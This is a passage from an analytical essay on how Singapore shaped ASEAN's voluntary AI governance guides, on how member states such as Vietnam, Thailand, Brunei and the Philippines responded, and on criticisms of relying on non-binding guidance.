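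ASEAN left out at least one of the paper's concerns. Singapore's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, issued in 2024, says the paper also raised value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. This is not one of ASEAN's six risks, and ASEAN does not explain why. Ten governments with different laws on speech and religion may have struggled to agree on whose values an AI system should follow, or the drafters may have found the concept too abstract for a practical guide.

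ASEAN proposed that policymakers and developers work out how to share responsibility for generative AI. It also suggested using digital watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated content. It left fuller guidance to the proposed working group, which later produced the Expanded Guide.

### The notes and case studies

Of the Guide's 35 notes, 13 cite Singapore public bodies or IMDA's AI Verify Foundation. These notes refer to nine documents, four of them cited twice. Another six notes cite the OECD, including one that cites its web page about AI Verify, and three cite NIST. No note cites a document from another ASEAN member, although the main text names the data protection laws of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam alongside Singapore's.

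The count is only a rough measure of influence. Some notes only suggest further reading, and the passages closest to the Model Framework have no note crediting it. The Guide cites the framework once, in the introduction, as an example of existing work on AI governance. A reader relying on the notes would learn that Annex A came from Singapore, but not that the structure of the central chapter did too.

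Singapore is equally prominent in the examples. In its advice to governments on training and testing tools, the guide describes programmes from only one country, Singapore. Three of the six case studies are also Singaporean: UCARE.AI, the Ministry of Education and the government's Smart Nation Group. The others come from the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company Gojek, and the global professional services firm EY. Seven of ASEAN's ten members have no case study. The Smart Nation Group example is an odd choice because it concerns large language models, a form of generative AI, while the guide covers traditional AI.

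The UCARE.AI case also predates the Guide. PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* records that the company featured in Singapore's first volume in January 2020, when IMDA listed the subject of the case as medical bill forecasting. ASEAN's version still describes how the company "turned to the Model AI Governance Framework" to make its systems reliable. The case therefore shows a company following Singapore's advice four years before ASEAN published any of its own.

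## How did Singapore spread its voluntary approach, and which countries took it up?

Singapore already had a finished text when ASEAN needed one, and it led the work on the regional version, the ASEAN Guide. It then chaired the group that handled the follow-up. ASEAN's data rules had gone through a similar process three years earlier.

On 22 January 2021, at the meeting where they adopted the Digital Masterplan, ASEAN's digital ministers approved two voluntary tools for businesses. The Data Management Framework sets out how a company can classify and protect its data. The Model Contractual Clauses are ready-made contract terms for transferring personal data across borders. A working group chaired by Singapore prepared both, and PDPC later advised companies in Singapore on using the clauses to comply with national law.

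It is less clear that Singapore supplied the original text. The clauses had an obvious forerunner, the EU's standard contractual clauses, which companies had used for the same purpose since 2001. Companies don't have to adopt the ASEAN clauses, but the clauses have more legal force than the ASEAN Guide because two companies that sign them have a binding contract.

### The working group on AI governance

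Senior digital officials set up the WG-AI in Phnom Penh in March 2024, a month after the ministers endorsed the Guide. Singapore's IMDA, which chairs the group, says the ministers widened the group's task in January 2025 to leading and coordinating ASEAN's AI initiatives. The chair of the ministers' meeting changes every year and had passed from Singapore to Thailand by then, but IMDA still chaired the WG-AI in September 2025. Singapore therefore kept its influence over the drafting after its year as host ended.

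The group held its fourth and fifth meetings in Singapore, in June and September 2025. The June meeting coincided with a Microsoft seminar on AI, and the September meeting with a course for policy leaders that Google helped to run. IMDA names both companies as partners of the group.

In 2025 Malaysia chaired ASEAN and tried to establish itself as a regional leader in AI. It gained an institution when ASEAN's leaders agreed that year in Kuala Lumpur to create an AI safety network, as Newswav's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* reported. But in the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration*, ASEAN's digital ministers put both policy harmonisation and safety work "under the lead" of the WG-AI, which Singapore chaired, and called the network a supporting mechanism.

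### The Expanded Guide

ASEAN released the Expanded Guide, the WG-AI's first major product, on 17 January 2025. Less than eight months earlier, Singapore had published the final version of its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. The Expanded Guide uses that framework's nine headings in the same order.

| Heading in both documents | What the Expanded Guide proposes for ASEAN |
|---|---|
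| Accountability | Agree on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Share datasets in regional languages and develop a common approach to personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree on what developers should disclose |
| Incident reporting | Agree on what counts as an incident and how to track it |
| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
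| Security | Coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, share knowledge and write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Share methods for showing where content came from |
| Safety and alignment research and development | Share research and identify regional priorities |
| AI for public good | Collect good examples and educate the public |

The resemblance goes beyond the headings. Both documents use cloud computing as a model for shared responsibility, and both compare a developer's disclosures to food labels. The Expanded Guide also gives amounts in Singapore dollars, putting the opportunity from generative AI in the Asia-Pacific at nearly S$6 trillion and converting a Thai government investment of US$3 million into S$3.8 million. A regional document doesn't need that conversion, which suggests that someone in Singapore prepared at least part of the text.

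ASEAN narrowed the advice. Singapore addressed its framework to companies and researchers as well as governments, while the Expanded Guide's recommendations are only for ASEAN-level policymakers and explicitly exclude national ones. Most are for ASEAN to discuss, share or develop something. The Expanded Guide has no generative AI equivalent of Annex A for companies to use.

ASEAN also dropped a proposal from Singapore's framework, which discussed indemnities and insurance as safety nets for users when something goes wrong. The Expanded Guide's section on accountability mentions neither. However, the Expanded Guide lists value alignment, which the 2024 Guide had left out, among the long-term risks of advanced AI, along with loss of human control and help with making weapons.

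The Expanded Guide lists 32 documents that its drafters consulted. Five come from Singapore, including the second edition of the Model Framework, the 2024 generative AI framework and a paper by the country's central bank. None comes from the government of another ASEAN member. Most of the others come from outside the region, including five from the US government and three from the OECD.

The four main use cases are more balanced than those in the 2024 Guide. Vietnam and Thailand each have a case about a language model, and Accenture, a global consulting firm, describes its internal controls. Singapore's case is Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation for testing applications built on large language models. It scores the applications' answers to standard sets of questions and automates red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

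The summary of Moonshot comes directly after a proposal that ASEAN agree on a list of preferred testing tools. Moonshot would be an obvious candidate for such a list. If it were included, the AI Verify Foundation, which supplied an example in 2024, would be supplying something close to a regional standard, though still a voluntary one.

Accenture's experts advised on the text, its programme appears as a model of good practice, and the S$6 trillion estimate comes from its research. Accenture sells AI services, so it had a commercial interest in guidance that encourages companies to adopt AI. The Expanded Guide discloses all three contributions but does not discuss the conflict of interest.

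### Singapore's tools outside ASEAN

In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so that a company using one could see which parts of the other it had covered. Singapore also worked with Rwanda on an *AI Playbook for Small States*, launched in 2024. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025) cites the playbook as evidence that distant countries can face similar problems in AI policy.

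### Which countries followed the voluntary model?

Brunei is the clearest case of adoption. Its 2025 guide has the same title as the ASEAN guide, cites it, and also applies to all sectors and technologies. Singapore's influence on Brunei was probably indirect, because Brunei used a regional text whose central chapter follows Singapore's Model Framework.

Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, issued in September 2024, are also voluntary. However, their seven principles come from Malaysia's 2021 AI roadmap, which predates the ASEAN Guide. The government was preparing an AI governance bill by late 2025, so it did not regard guidelines as enough.

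Trajano reports that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar follow the ASEAN Guide closely in regional work, but in September 2025 none of them had a national AI strategy, though Cambodia was consulting the public on a draft. For governments with little capacity of their own, a regional text may be the only detailed AI guidance available, which makes it useful even if few companies apply it.

Four larger members have moved towards binding rules, or at least considered them:

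- **Vietnam** passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and places legal duties on those who develop and deploy them, with the strictest duties for high-risk systems. This is much closer to the EU's AI Act than to Singapore's approach.
- **Thailand** had a draft decree under review in September 2025 that also took its risk categories from the EU. It would require deployers to register high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance, and would ban some uses and penalise violations. A separate draft law aimed to lower regulatory barriers and promote innovation.
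- **Indonesia** has mostly adapted existing law. Its law on electronic transactions treats AI as an "electronic agent" and makes the operator liable unless the user was negligent. A presidential regulation on AI was in draft in September 2025. Trajano sees similarities with both the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's work.
- **The Philippines** has rules for particular uses, including transparency requirements for AI in elections, and has added a national framework.

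President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. adopted that framework by executive order on 12 November 2026. According to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026), the order creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports to the president. The framework covers ethics, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and resources. These headings are consistent with Singapore's approach but too general to show where the framework came from.

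Two bills in the Philippine House of Representatives take a different approach. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *From principles to practice*, explain that House Bills 2827 and 3195 would each list five fundamental rights concerning AI. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* also had five principles and is a more likely model than Singapore's frameworks, which offer companies guidance on managing risk and do not give individuals new rights.

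Singapore has also made exceptions to its own voluntary approach. In October 2024, its Parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. The government kept its voluntary tools but was willing to legislate against a specific harm it could define.

### Citing the Guide and changing practice

Governments often mention the ASEAN Guide, but doing so requires very little of them. In ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), the ministers recognise both the Guide and the Expanded Guide in the opening paragraphs, in a list that also includes a United Nations resolution. This shows that the Guide has diplomatic standing, but not that any ministry or company does anything differently.

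Vietnam endorsed the ASEAN Guide without adopting a purely voluntary approach. In January 2026, Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh called for effective implementation of the Guide, according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*. Five weeks earlier, Vietnam's National Assembly had passed the region's first general AI law. The two positions are compatible, since a company can use the Guide's advice to prepare for legal duties.

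Brunei's guide is stronger evidence because its government used the regional text to write it. But the guide is also voluntary, and its publication does not show how companies responded. It would be better evidence if companies completed Annex A and then changed or withdrew a system, or if regulators asked to see the completed form.

The case studies do not show that ASEAN's guide changed how companies govern AI. Accenture began the programme described in the Expanded Guide in 2022, two years before ASEAN had a guide. ASEAN also states that companies are "actively" deploying Project Moonshot, but gives no number of users and no example of a problem that the toolkit led a company to fix.

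### What happened to the Philippine proposal?

The most direct challenge to the voluntary approach came two weeks before ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide. Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House, said in Davos that his country would propose a regional legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. The Philippines would base the proposal on its own draft legislation, according to Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024).

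By the end of 2025 this looked unlikely. *Regional and Domestic Interests in the Philippines’ ASEAN Agenda* (2025), a commentary by Jose Miguelito Enriquez for the Singapore research institute RSIS, gave two reasons. Negotiating a legal framework could take years, and the Philippines had less developed AI governance at home than some of its neighbours, which weakened its case for leading the region. Enriquez thought frameworks for particular sectors, such as health care and finance, would suit the Philippine chairmanship better.

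ASEAN does not appear to have adopted a regional AI law before its summit in Manila closed on 17 November 2026. The next day, Orcullo (2026) reported in *Hernandez Urges ASEAN Collaboration to Tackle AI's Growing Threat* that a senior Philippine lawmaker was still urging the region's parliaments to work together on AI legislation. The Philippines had signed its own national framework only five days before the summit ended. Romualdez's plan depended on having a domestic law to offer as a template, but the bills were still pending in August 2026. Singapore already had finished texts to offer in 2023.

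Something closer to Enriquez's suggestion happened in finance. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reported that Southeast Asian banking associations agreed in Manila to advance a common baseline for AI governance in banks. This was an industry initiative, though, with no clear link to the ASEAN Guide.

ASEAN also signed a binding agreement that touches on AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, but it came out of trade negotiations. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that the agreement, signed on 14 November 2026, sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It is due to start in early 2027, with countries moving at different speeds. *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026) describes it as the first legally binding agreement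 of its kind to cover the whole region.

The Philippines handed the 2027 chairmanship to Singapore at the close of the summit. Teo had already said in June that Singapore would use its year as chair to align AI governance across the region and invest in shared governance toolkits (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore also has a framework ready for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, which IMDA launched in January 2026. Neither ASEAN guide gives detailed advice on such systems.

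### Criticisms of the voluntary approach

Fong, who thought a more ambitious ASEAN text would have failed, still saw problems with the Guide, including the cost of following it. A small firm may struggle to pay for bias testing, staff training and detailed records. ASEAN's answer is to let companies choose measures that fit their size and risks, and free tools such as AI Verify and Moonshot reduce the cost of software. But someone still has to run the tests and interpret the results. A small firm that skips the expensive steps leaves its customers with less protection, even if its system is as risky as a large company's.

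Fong also pointed to the lack of legal recourse. If a bank ignores the Guide and its faulty AI system rejects a loan applicant, the applicant cannot use the Guide to claim compensation. Singapore usually replies that existing laws still apply, but those laws protect people better in some countries than in others. In Indonesia the operator may be liable under the law on electronic transactions, while a Cambodian applicant in early 2024 did not even have a general data protection law to rely on. Voluntary guidance therefore protects people least in the countries with the weakest laws, and leaving insurance and indemnities out of the Expanded Guide was a missed opportunity.

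Elina Noor, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that Southeast Asia needs proposals for AI governance that come from its own experience. The Expanded Guide partly meets this need, with models trained on Thai and Vietnamese text and a plan for benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures. However, it applies local knowledge mainly to data and testing. The structure of its advice comes from Singapore, and its list of sources suggests that the drafters paid more attention to the United States and the OECD than to Indonesia or Vietnam.

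Both supporters and critics of the Guide want to avoid fragmentation. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, accept that non-binding texts give countries useful flexibility, but warn that people and companies may face different levels of protection and accountability across the region. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) uses the same concern to argue for binding regional rules. Trajano also wants ASEAN to consider enforceable rules, starting with an assessment of which countries are ready for them. She thinks Singapore could lead this work and may be wasting its position by continuing to prefer guidance.

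Binding rules would not necessarily solve the problem. If ASEAN waited until Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were ready, the other members would probably pass different laws in the meantime. If it moved sooner, some governments might sign rules they could not enforce. ASEAN avoided this choice in 2024 by keeping its approach voluntary, when no member had a general AI law. The choice is harder to avoid now that Vietnam has such a law, because Vietnam can change how it interprets a guide at a ministers' meeting but needs its National Assembly to amend a law.
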